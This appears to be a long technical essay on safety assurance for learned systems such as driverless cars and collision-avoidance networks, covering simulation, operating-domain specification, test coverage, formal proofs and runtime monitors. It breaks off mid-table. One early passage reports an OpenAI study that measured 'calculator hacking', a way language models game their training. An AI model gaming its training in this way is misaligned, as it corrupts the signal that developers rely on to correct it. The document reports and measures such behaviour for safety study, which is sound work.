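A simulator can closely match a real car in typical runs and still be far off on how often the car fails. Suppose it predicts that the car's closest distance to a pedestrian in one kind of encounter averages 4.75 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the distances follow a bell curve, the car hits the pedestrian about once in a million encounters. If the real car comes 25 centimetres closer on average, and its distances vary 10 per cent more, it hits the pedestrian about 21 times in a million. Engineers would need about 60 track runs to measure the average to within 25 centimetres and about 190 to measure the variation to within 10 per cent. They would still be assuming that the bell curve holds for one-in-a-million events, which a few hundred runs cannot test.

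OpenAI has compared simulated failure rates with real ones for its language models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they counted the same kinds in real use. Most predictions across three releases were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For the newest model, though, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It did better for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

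The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", the company's name for one way of gaming the training process. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. To find out why, the researchers reran the new model in the simulator on conversations from its own release, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulator and not from a change in what users asked. The simulator caused most of the largest errors, partly because it could not faithfully reproduce the model's tools. With a perfect simulator, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

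A maker of driverless cars could do the same by replaying drives its current software had made on the road. A few weeks of driving would give a good comparison for frequent events such as hard braking, but the real rate of deaths would be as hard to measure as before.

### Conditions that the simulator leaves out

A failure probability also depends on how often each condition arises. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines it by counting each input on which a network errs in proportion to that input's probability in use. If drivers brake hard more often in a new city, a tester who used importance sampling can easily correct the estimate by recalculating the weights, without rerunning any tests.

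The tester cannot do that for a condition nobody listed. If nobody thought of rolling roadblocks, the simulator contains no police car weaving across the freeway, and the assumed distribution gives that event a probability of zero. Even if an AI agent happened to generate one, it would add nothing to the estimated failure rate until someone assigned it a probability.

Defenders of falsification can reply that a hazard is worth removing even if nobody knows its probability. In the school-bus case, if the faulty release passed about one bus in 1,200, as the citations roughly suggested, 3,600 varied encounters in a simulator that reproduced the fault would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposing it before the release reached the street. Engineers can also check a failure much more easily than a failure rate. If the simulator shows a car driving past a bus, they can recreate that encounter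 on a track and see within a day whether the real car does the same.

How much safer the car becomes depends on which failures the search finds. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find behaviour too rare to matter in use, and can miss common failures if it covers the wrong situations. An assessor also cannot use the number of failures that engineers have found and fixed to work out how many remain. Good's estimate does not help, because a targeted search deliberately changes how often different surprises appear.

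## Specifying operating conditions and measuring test coverage

Engineers can test, weight or count only the conditions that someone has described. For an automated vehicle, this description is called the operational design domain. An assessor needs it to be precise before judging how much of it the tests have covered.

### Writing a domain for a road vehicle

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle in a small town. It could describe the shuttle's operating conditions using ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which sorts them into three groups. Scenery means things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the shuttle itself and other road users.

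For each group, the engineers list the parameters that could affect the shuttle and set a range for each. They might allow daylight, speeds of up to 50 km/h and rain of up to 10 mm an hour. Then they state what they exclude, which can be a single condition, such as level crossings, or a combination. For example, the shuttle may cope with heavy rain and with 45 km/h separately, but be unable to stop in time at 45 km/h in heavy rain.

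Next they compare the ODD with the real conditions in the town, which ISO calls the target operational domain. ISO warns that no practical ODD will cover everything in that domain, so the company has to decide what the shuttle does at the ODD's boundary, such as pulling into the nearest safe stopping place. If rain can intensify by 1 mm an hour every minute, and the shuttle may need two minutes to reach a safe place, it has to start looking for one when the rain reaches 8 mm an hour.

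ISO's scheme also sorts test scenarios into those inside the domain, outside it and at its boundary. Scenarios outside the domain show whether someone could switch the system on in conditions it was not designed for.

### From words to logical constraints

A specification is formal if its rules determine whether any given combination of values is inside the domain. "Daylight" is not formal, because people can disagree about whether it includes dusk. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) defines an ODD as a set of possible parameter values and a list of rules. A combination of values is inside the domain if it satisfies every rule.

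The shuttle's domain includes these limits. By day, it may drive at up to 50 km/h in rain of up to 5 mm an hour, and at up to 30 km/h in heavier rain of up to 10 mm an hour. It may not drive on a wet road near freezing.

To write this as constraints, let *L* be the light in lux, *v* the speed in km/h, *r* the rain in mm an hour and *T* the road temperature in degrees Celsius:

- *L* ≥ 1,000
- 0 ≤ *v* ≤ 50
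- 0 ≤ *r* ≤ 10
- *r* > 5 ⇒ *v* ≤ 30
- not (road wet and *T* < 3)

The arrow means "if the first, then the second". A shuttle doing 40 km/h in 6 mm of rain is outside the domain, even though each value is within its own range. A program can check every test and every recorded minute of driving against these rules. To write them, the engineers must also decide things they might otherwise have put off, such as how cold "near freezing" is.

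A formal specification can still be wrong. These constraints allow the shuttle to drive straight towards a low sun, because none of them covers the sun's position.

### Two domains in aviation

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, separates two domains in its concept paper on machine learning. The "operational domain" covers the whole system, so it corresponds to what road engineers call the "operational design domain" (ODD). EASA uses that term for the conditions in which the learned component has to work.

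*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines operating domains for PYCASX, a research system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, and for its component that gives vertical advice. The domain of the whole system includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and vertical speeds of up to 5,000 feet a minute, excludes adverse weather, and requires both aircraft to broadcast their positions by a radio system called ADS-B. The vertical component needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, so its domain has a parameter for relative altitude. A pair of aircraft at 20,000 and 20,500 feet is therefore the same case as a pair at 40,000 and 40,500.

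A component that uses a camera needs parameters that may not appear in the system's domain, such as contrast, or blur from vibration. Werner and colleagues also record which sensor supplies each value and how often different values should occur.

The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) describes a take-off component that must handle altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There are too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train a model on, so the model covers only altitudes of zero and above, and another function has to handle airports below sea level. EASA also allows a component's range to be wider than the system's in exceptional cases, because training on extra conditions may improve the model. An aviation assessor therefore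 has to ask which domain a manufacturer means when it reports that it tested "the whole ODD".

### Deciding what belongs in the domain

Werner and colleagues rely mainly on experts. Their engineers start from a description of how pilots will use the system, divide the surroundings into six layers and look for relevant conditions in each. They then consult existing standards and ask specialists to review the result, which is also how EASA expects applicants to check that the parameters are complete. The engineers record each condition in a table as included or excluded. They treat any condition missing from the table as having no effect on the system, and have to check that this is true. The approach works only if the experts think of everything that matters. If the shuttle's table leaves out police officers directing traffic, for example, a junction with an officer counts as inside the domain,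 and nobody has a reason to test it.

Kaakai and colleagues take the data points that a learned component could receive and sort them by their position relative to the domain. They call a point an "edge case" only if exactly one parameter is at its limit, and a "corner case" if several are. Some corner cases are impossible. An aircraft can't stand still on a runway at 15,000 feet, they note, because no runway is that high. Other points are in the wrong place because of a mistake. If a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, the model receives a plausible altitude and gives advice for the wrong one. Sorting the data shows engineers which kinds of error need a safeguard, but it depends on having the right parameters and on training data that represent real operation.

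Christensen and colleagues derive the boundary itself from recordings. Their method surrounds each recorded condition with a bell-shaped zone, in which a score falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. Where zones overlap, the scores combine:

total score = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)(1 − *a*₃) …

If two nearby recordings each give a point a score of 0.6, its combined score is 0.84. The point is inside the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 10 per cent of genuine recorded conditions would fall outside.

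A simpler method stretches a single boundary around all the recordings, like a rubber sheet, but this also encloses the gaps between them. In a test on collision-avoidance data, the researchers left one region out of the recordings. The stretched boundary wrongly accepted 55 per cent of points from that region, while the new method accepted 4 per cent. When the researchers marked the region's points as forbidden, the new method accepted about half a per cent.

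The new method also rejected many conditions that belonged, recognising only 59 per cent of the test points inside the known domain for vertical advice and 46 per cent for horizontal advice. Most of the points it missed were in areas the recordings did not cover. More seriously, the method finds where data are dense, which may not be where the system is safe. If a fleet had often driven past stopped school buses, its recordings would include those encounters, and the method would place them inside the domain. Christensen and colleagues therefore offer the method as a supplement to expert judgement.

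None of these approaches determines how much weight each condition should have in the results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent in a test with 100 cats and 900 dogs, even though both tests cover both animals. In Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats, the correct figure is 90.7 per cent.

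Wiesbrock therefore attaches a probability to every class of conditions. A railway or road has too many combinations of conditions to estimate each one separately, so engineers state how common each value is and how some values depend on others, such as temperature on the season. An algorithm then calculates the joint probabilities. Testers can draw test cases in those proportions, or reweight the results of tests they have already run. This approach assumes that someone knows the frequencies, that they stay the same after approval, and that the list of conditions is complete. One of the other methods must supply that list.

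### What a coverage figure counts

Suppose a domain has ten parameters, and engineers divide the range of each into ten bins. A manufacturer could truthfully report 100 per cent coverage after very different amounts of testing:

| What the tests must include | Number of items | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every bin of every parameter | 100 | 10 |
| Every pair of bins from two parameters | 4,500 | about 120 |
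| Every combination of all ten parameters | 10,000,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

The second figure is 4,500 because ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations of bins. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair, which is why so few tests are enough. Testing every combination of all ten parameters at one per second would take about 317 years.

Testing pairs finds any fault that depends on just two values, provided the bins are fine enough. It can miss faults that need three, such as the air-bag fault described earlier. Four tests cover every pair of the conditions that together set off the air bags:

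| Test | Radio on | Driver braking | Window moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Pair coverage is 100 per cent, and the air bags never go off.

### A coverage study of collision avoidance

EASA's guidance expects "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" but doesn't specify how to demonstrate it. In April 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center proposed a procedure that counts full combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The procedure has five steps:

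1. Group parameters that describe similar things, such as the type and the intensity of rain. VerticalCAS has only five parameters, so the researchers skipped this step.
2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and whether physics fixes the relationship or engineers must estimate it from data.
3. Use those relationships to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. Divide each remaining range into bins, with finer bins where small differences matter more.
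5. Check which combinations of bins the existing tests have reached, and list the rest.

The researchers used 100 bins for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed and 60 for the seconds left until the aircraft are closest. With nine possible values for the system's previous advice, that makes 55,296,000 combinations. They then left out the previous advice and assumed the other aircraft was flying level, which reduced the number to 192,000.

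Two physical constraints cut it further. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to meet in time. The researchers count a vertical gap of less than 100 feet as a near collision, and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. The largest gap that matters with *t* seconds left is therefore

100 + 53.3*t* feet, up to the domain's limit of 1,500

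With ten seconds left, that is 633 feet. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart. Together, the constraints cut the number of combinations by 60 per cent, to 76,416.

The researchers compared these with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations, which had reached only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6 per cent. The low figure is unsurprising, since nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but it shows that the amount of testing is a poor guide to its spread. If the same number of rows had been scattered evenly at random over the 192,000 combinations, only about seven would have remained empty. The data had reached just 6,455 of them, and the constraints later removed more than two-thirds of those.

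The most useful result is the list of 74,415 combinations that no simulation had reached. Engineers can turn each one into a new scenario, run it, and repeat the count until the list is empty.

The reduction is less reliable than the count. Stefani and colleagues report that it preserves every safety-relevant combination, but that depends on the other aircraft flying level. Suppose the other aircraft is 1,000 feet away vertically with ten seconds left, and each aircraft is heading for the other's altitude at 3,200 feet a minute. They will close more than 1,000 feet and may collide, yet the 633-foot limit excludes the encounter. The researchers explain that when the other aircraft can manoeuvre, the limit should use the sum of both vertical speeds, which would raise it to 1,167 feet.

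Excluding encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable for a system that gives advice. A pilot 200 feet below another aircraft and descending is in no danger, unless the system wrongly tells the pilot to climb. Tests of such encounters could reveal that fault, but the second constraint excludes them. Because nobody will test the excluded combinations, an assessor should review them at least as carefully as the remaining ones.

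### How full coverage can miss a danger

In the VerticalCAS study, one data point is enough to cover a combination. Stefani and colleagues accept that this shows only that someone tested the combination, and that the system may still behave wrongly there. If a fault affects 1 per cent of the conditions within a combination, a single random test has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding such a fault in each combination, testers would need about 300 tests per combination, or 23 million in total.

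Smaller bins would help separate dangerous conditions from safe ones. Wiesbrock suggests dividing a class until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere inside it, though he concedes that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. In his example, a train's system is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, so a test with a single class for "person" would hide that the system misses people with dark skin at twice the allowed rate. However, dividing bins quickly increases the number of combinations. Halving the width of every bin in a domain with ten parameters multiplies that number by 1,024.

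Changing the bin size cannot make up for a missing parameter. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off component whose specification lists only altitude and speed, measured as a Mach number. It leaves out air temperature, which affects the Mach number, so an aircraft at Mach 0.3 can get a response meant for one at Mach 0.225. If engineers later added temperature in ten bins, and all their tests fell in one of them, coverage would drop from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. Similarly, a test plan whose parameters described only the street, weather and traffic would have had no bin for the remote assistant's wrong answer in the Austin school-bus violation of January 2026.

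Engineers can also reach full coverage by redrawing the domain around the tests they have. In the extreme case, they derive the domain from a set of recordings and measure coverage with the same recordings, which guarantees a high figure. Excluding conditions where the system failed is easier to defend, and often sensible, but it distorts the statistics. Suppose a system fails in 1 per cent of encounters whatever the conditions, and 500 tests produce five failures. The engineers exclude a small region around each failure, removing 50 tests and leaving 450 without failures. The zero-failure bound then appears to show a failure rate below 0.7 per cent, although the true rate is still 1 per cent. To avoid this, an assessor can require the manufacturer to fix the domain before testing, or to run new tests after every change to it.

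A limit on the domain also protects people only if someone notices when the system crosses it. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a system may have no way to detect a condition that its parameters leave out. Even a listed condition can be undetectable. PYCASX excludes adverse weather, but its only sensors are a GPS receiver and the ADS-B radio, neither of which measures the weather, so the pilot has to decide when to stop relying on it. The system also requires every nearby aircraft to broadcast its position. If another aircraft's transmitter fails, the encounter is outside the domain, but PYCASX can't distinguish this from there being no aircraft there.

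## Proving behaviour within the specified conditions

Even a test programme that reaches every combination of listed conditions tries only a few points in each. A proof can cover every point, including those a random test would almost never hit. But it holds only for a stated model and a stated set of inputs, so an assessor has to examine both.

### A property of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Developers therefore tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks, which take up less than three megabytes in total. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice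 ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, point out that such tests cannot rule out faults at the points in between, so they tried to prove ten properties of the networks instead. One property concerns an aircraft straight ahead that is flying towards the drone. It applies when all of these hold:

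- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the other aircraft is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- its heading is at least 3.10 radians from the drone's, so almost exactly opposite
- the drone flies at 980 feet a second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more

For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

These limits define a five-dimensional box that fills about one 40-millionth of the full range of inputs. If a tester picked 1.5 million points uniformly at random, there would be about a 4 per cent chance that at least one fell in the box. Katz and colleagues proved the property for every point in the box, on all 42 networks they checked, in just under eight hours of computing.

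The box also shows how little a proof may cover. Two aircraft approaching each other at those speeds close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second, so the proof is no evidence that the drone would have turned in time. The proof also does not apply at 1,900 feet, and it assumes that the five input numbers are correct.

### How a solver checks every input

Most of the arithmetic in these networks is weighted sums. The exceptions are 300 units in each network, called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once a solver fixes which units are passing numbers on, the whole network is linear, and standard methods can determine whether any point in the box breaks the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the solver must rule out most of them without checking each one.

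A network with two units shows how this works. The input *x* lies between −1 and 1. The first unit outputs *x* when *x* is positive, the second outputs −*x* when *x* is negative, and the network adds the two outputs. The proof must show that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property.
2. The solver splits the problem. If *x* is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero and the sum is *x*, which is at most 1.
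3. If *x* is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the sum is −*x*, which is also at most 1.

The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many values of *x*. Today's leading tools also calculate bounds and split only where the bounds are too loose. Reluplex instead used a technique based on a linear programming algorithm, but it too split only when necessary, often on only about 10 per cent of the units.

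A solver can return a proof or a counterexample, or it can run out of time. In 2017 researchers got all three results. One property took more than four and a half days of computing to prove on 41 networks, and the solver timed out on the other four. For another, the solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to fix this by retraining. A third property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the property itself was wrong. The networks were built to favour repeating their previous advice, and the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable for that reason.

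### What the 2026 competition handled

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen of them. ACAS Xu has become routine. Three tools settled all 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The largest network was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These are the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on five of the tasks:

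| Task | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16, but 77 queries about them remained unresolved because their arithmetic is more complicated.

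The inputs that a proof covers matter more to an assessor than the size of the network. Each VGGNet-16 proof covers small changes to one chosen photograph. The proofs about indoor objects cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties, and the winning tool found counterexamples to most of them.

Developers can train a network to withstand larger changes, but it may then be less accurate. In the competition, a network trained to withstand brightness changes of 2 parts in 255 classified 84 per cent of its test images correctly, while a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255 classified 57 per cent correctly.

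The tools also make mistakes. The winner gave 3,164 accepted answers on the main set of tasks and received one penalty for a wrong or unsupported answer. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, received none, and the fourth-placed tool received 94 penalties. These counts are minimums, because a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries. It may be right, but the designers of that task had removed most inputs with known counterexamples, and ACT received ten penalties elsewhere. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

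Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verification methods treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round, so two programs running the same network may give different results for an input very close to the limit. An engineer can leave a small margin for this if someone has worked out how large the rounding errors can get.

### A provable rule for following another car

Engineers can also write explicit rules for parts of a driving system and prove properties of those rules. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) accept that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot escape if another vehicle swerves into it. They aim for a car that never causes a crash and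 allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

One RSS rule sets the minimum gap to the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car meanwhile accelerates as hard as it can for its whole reaction time, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. In the form that *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives, with simpler symbols, the gap is

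*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* that of the front car, *ρ* is the rear car's reaction time and *a* its hardest acceleration. The rear car will brake at *b* or harder, and the front car at no more than *B*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

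Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres a second (90 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 10 metres per second squared. Then

*d* = 12.5 + 0.25 + 67.6 − 31.25 = 49.1 metres

which is a gap of about two seconds.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a theorem prover to prove that cars following this rule do not collide. In their model, the rear car may do anything within its limits while the gap is at least *d*, and must brake at *b* or harder when the gap is smaller. The proof relies on the condition that if both cars braked now, the rear car at *b* and the front car at *B*, the rear car would stop behind the front one. The condition holds at the start, and they proved that each round of decisions and movement preserves it, so it holds after any number of rounds. The proof covers every controller that stays within these limits, whether engineers wrote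 it or trained it.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- the cars start at least *d* apart
- the front car never brakes harder than *B*
- the rear car reacts within *ρ* and can always brake at *b*
- it measures the gap and both speeds correctly

A driver who cuts in closely breaks the first assumption. Under RSS, that driver would be to blame for a resulting crash, but the passengers could still be hurt. The second assumption fails if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead. In the example, the rear car could hit the wreck at up to 64 km/h, even though it had kept the required gap. The rear car would need a gap of 80 metres to allow for such a stop, and other drivers would keep moving into it.

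### Choosing what to assume about other people

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what automated vehicles should assume about other road users. It requires developers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. An overview issued shortly before the standard (IEEE, 2022) defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of seven common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view, the overview lists what the developer must put a limit on. For a car following another, that is how hard the vehicle ahead is assumed to brake.

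The overview gives these limits as symbols without values. It notes that German rules let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, the value of *B* in the example. According to IEEE's working group, a companion guide from 2024 covers how to choose and validate values.

It can be hard to choose what maximum pedestrian speed to assume. The overview lists values from the research literature, including 1.8 metres a second for walking, 4.6 for a jaywalker and 12.4 for running. Suppose a pedestrian appears three metres to the side of a car's path, and the car must stop by the time the pedestrian gets there. With the reaction time and braking from the example, the car could travel at up to 21 km/h if pedestrians move no faster than 1.8 metres a second. At 4.6 metres a second the limit drops to about 3 km/h, and at 12.4 the pedestrian arrives before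 the car reacts. A developer who rules out every possible harm therefore gets a car that can't drive past a pavement, while a proof that assumes pedestrians walk is valid but doesn't cover a child running after a ball.

The standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction, and the working group warns that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

### Why perception resists proof

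In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two problems with proofs. The first is that people and tools can make errors in them, and if a proof is wrong, the true failure rate might be anything from very low to very high. Better tools can reduce this problem. The second, which they considered more fundamental, is that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real product or surroundings.

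The mismatch is worst in perception. "The gap is less than 49.1 metres" is a formal statement, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian. Developers use neural networks for this task largely because no such definition exists. Bensalem and colleagues list missing specifications among the main obstacles to guarantees for learned systems, and add that failures in such systems are so easy to find that a perfect system seems unlikely.

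Researchers therefore prove a related property called local robustness, which Katz and colleagues define as giving the same label to every input within a small distance of a chosen one. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a post would meet this definition if it made the same mistake on every slightly altered copy of the image. Even proofs for every photograph in the test set would not cover a person carrying a mattress across the road, because that image is not a slightly altered copy of any of them.

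Another substitute is a second neural network that generates the images. In one competition task, a generator takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. The solver then checks whether the distance that the network under test estimates from the picture stays close to the input distance. The conditions can therefore be specified with five numbers instead of individual pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce. If it was not trained on overturned lorries, they remain outside the specified conditions.

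RSS relies on statistical testing for perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Without this design, they estimate that a billion hours would be needed. Such a large reduction is possible if the systems fail independently. If each system fails in one hour in 30,000, both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours, and 90,000 hours without a failure would support the one-in-30,000 rate for each system.

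But the same conditions may be hard for both systems. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if one of two separately written programs fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose that one hour in 100 is foggy and all the sensing failures happen in fog. Each system then fails in one foggy hour in 300, and both fail together once in 9 million hours overall, 100 times as often as the independent calculation suggests. The same 90,000 hours of recordings would look equally good in either case.

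### The risk outside the domain

A proof applies only within the specified domain, so the total risk has two parts. Inside the domain, the risk is the chance that the proof or its model is wrong. Outside it, the risk depends on how often the system leaves the domain, how often the runtime monitor fails to detect this, and how often an undetected exit leads to harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that the proof is perfect. The car leaves its domain once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one exit in 1,000, and one miss in 100 kills someone. The rate is then

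1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour

which is ten times better than the EU's indicative rate. All of it comes from outside the domain, so an assessor has to ask what supports each of the three figures.

The first is easy to measure, as long as something other than the monitor records the exits. For the second, the zero-failure bound requires about 3,000 exits without a miss. At one exit per 1,000 hours, that is 3 million hours of driving, or ten months for 1,000 cars running ten hours a day. The third requires about 300 misses without a death. At one miss per million hours, that would take 300 million hours, as long as demonstrating 10⁻⁸ directly. The proof was meant to avoid this statistical problem, but the problem remains for the monitor and for what happens when it fails.

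Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to do without the third figure, which is to treat every violated assumption as a system failure. If every missed exit counts as a death, the rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the EU's figure.

Engineers can speed up the second measurement by staging exits on a track, for example with artificial rain. They could probably run 3,000 in a few weeks, but they can stage only conditions that somebody has listed. If one real exit in 100 involves an unlisted condition, and the monitor misses all of those exits, the share of missed exits rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 11 in 1,000. The death rate then rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the staged tests would not detect the increase.

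### Monitors that use live conditions

A simple monitor compares sensor readings with the domain's limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a more graded monitor for a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace which conditions contribute to it. They divide each condition into measurable bands. Fog has five, from visibility above 1,610 metres to below 60 metres. A Bayesian network, a diagram of conditions linked by probabilities, combines these conditions with evidence about the object detector and its training data. As the car drives, the network uses live readings to estimate how well the detector should be working and how uncertain that estimate is.

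This estimate is more useful than a single confidence figure fixed at approval, because an object detector may work well in daylight and badly in fog. To use it in the calculation above, an assessor would still need to know how often it stays high when the detector is failing. The developers choose the threshold below which the car stops, and a higher threshold catches more failures but also causes more unnecessary stops.

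The researchers also use simulated drives to refine the domain's limits automatically. Some of their example rules conflict. In the same light and fog, one rule places all speeds above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while another places speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if there is little or no rain. Driving at 60 km/h on a dry day is therefore both outside and inside the domain. Because the rules are formal, a program could find this conflict before anyone relied on the rules.

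### The case for formal rules

The same kind of check could have helped with Waymo's school-bus fault, in which the rule to stay stopped for a bus clashed with the rule to keep out of its way. A simplified formal version of the two rules would be:

- stopped for a bus with its signals on ⇒ speed = 0
- in the way of a priority vehicle ⇒ speed > 0

A solver searching for a situation in which no speed satisfies both rules would quickly find the case of a car that has stopped for a bus and is blocking its path. Before a car met that situation on the street, the engineers would have had to decide which rule took priority. The check would not have prevented the Austin violation of January 2026, because the remote assistant's wrong answer would have satisfied both rules.

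A proof can also remain valid after a software update, whereas the count of failure-free miles starts again with each one. Strauss and Mitsch's proof covers every controller that stays within its limits, so engineers who retrain the controller need only show that the new one does so. A small separate program, called a monitor, can enforce the limits by checking each command before it reaches the brakes, and it is far easier to verify than the controller. Engineers still have to test the sensors, the brakes, the monitor and the assumed limits on other road users. That is a lot of work, but they can test each separately, and tests of the brakes remain valid when the controller changes.

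The strongest argument for a formal proof is that its assumptions can be checked in ordinary use. A car can check in every mile of traffic whether the vehicle ahead has braked harder than the assumed limit, *B*, whereas a crash count grows only when there is a crash. Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week. If it saw no such braking in one week, and its sensors would have caught any, that would show it happens less than once in 1.3 million miles.

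Strauss and Mitsch generate monitors for this directly from the proved model. A monitor compares each set of measurements with the next and raises a flag if the model does not allow the change between them. The flag may come too late for the car that raises it if the vehicle ahead has already hit the lorry. But engineers can count the flags across the fleet, work out how often their value of *B* is wrong, and increase the following distance before the next such crash.

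## Deciding on approval in aviation and nuclear power

Proofs can settle some questions about part of an aircraft or a reactor, but an authority has to approve the whole machine. For the most dangerous failures, neither proof nor testing will show that the machine meets the target. Regulators in both industries faced this problem with conventional software long before anyone proposed using a neural network. Aviation authorities chose not to ask for a software failure rate. Nuclear regulators do ask for one, but they limit how low a rate anyone may claim.

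### Grading the work instead of the failure rate

Aircraft designers start with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function could fail and the worst effect of each failure. That effect sets the development assurance level (DAL) of the software involved, from A for software that could cause a catastrophe down to E for software that cannot affect safety. The level determines how many objectives in the software standard DO-178C developers must meet, and how many need an independent check.

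| Level | Worst effect | Limit for that effect, per flight hour | Objectives | With an independent check | Failure-free hours needed to show the limit |
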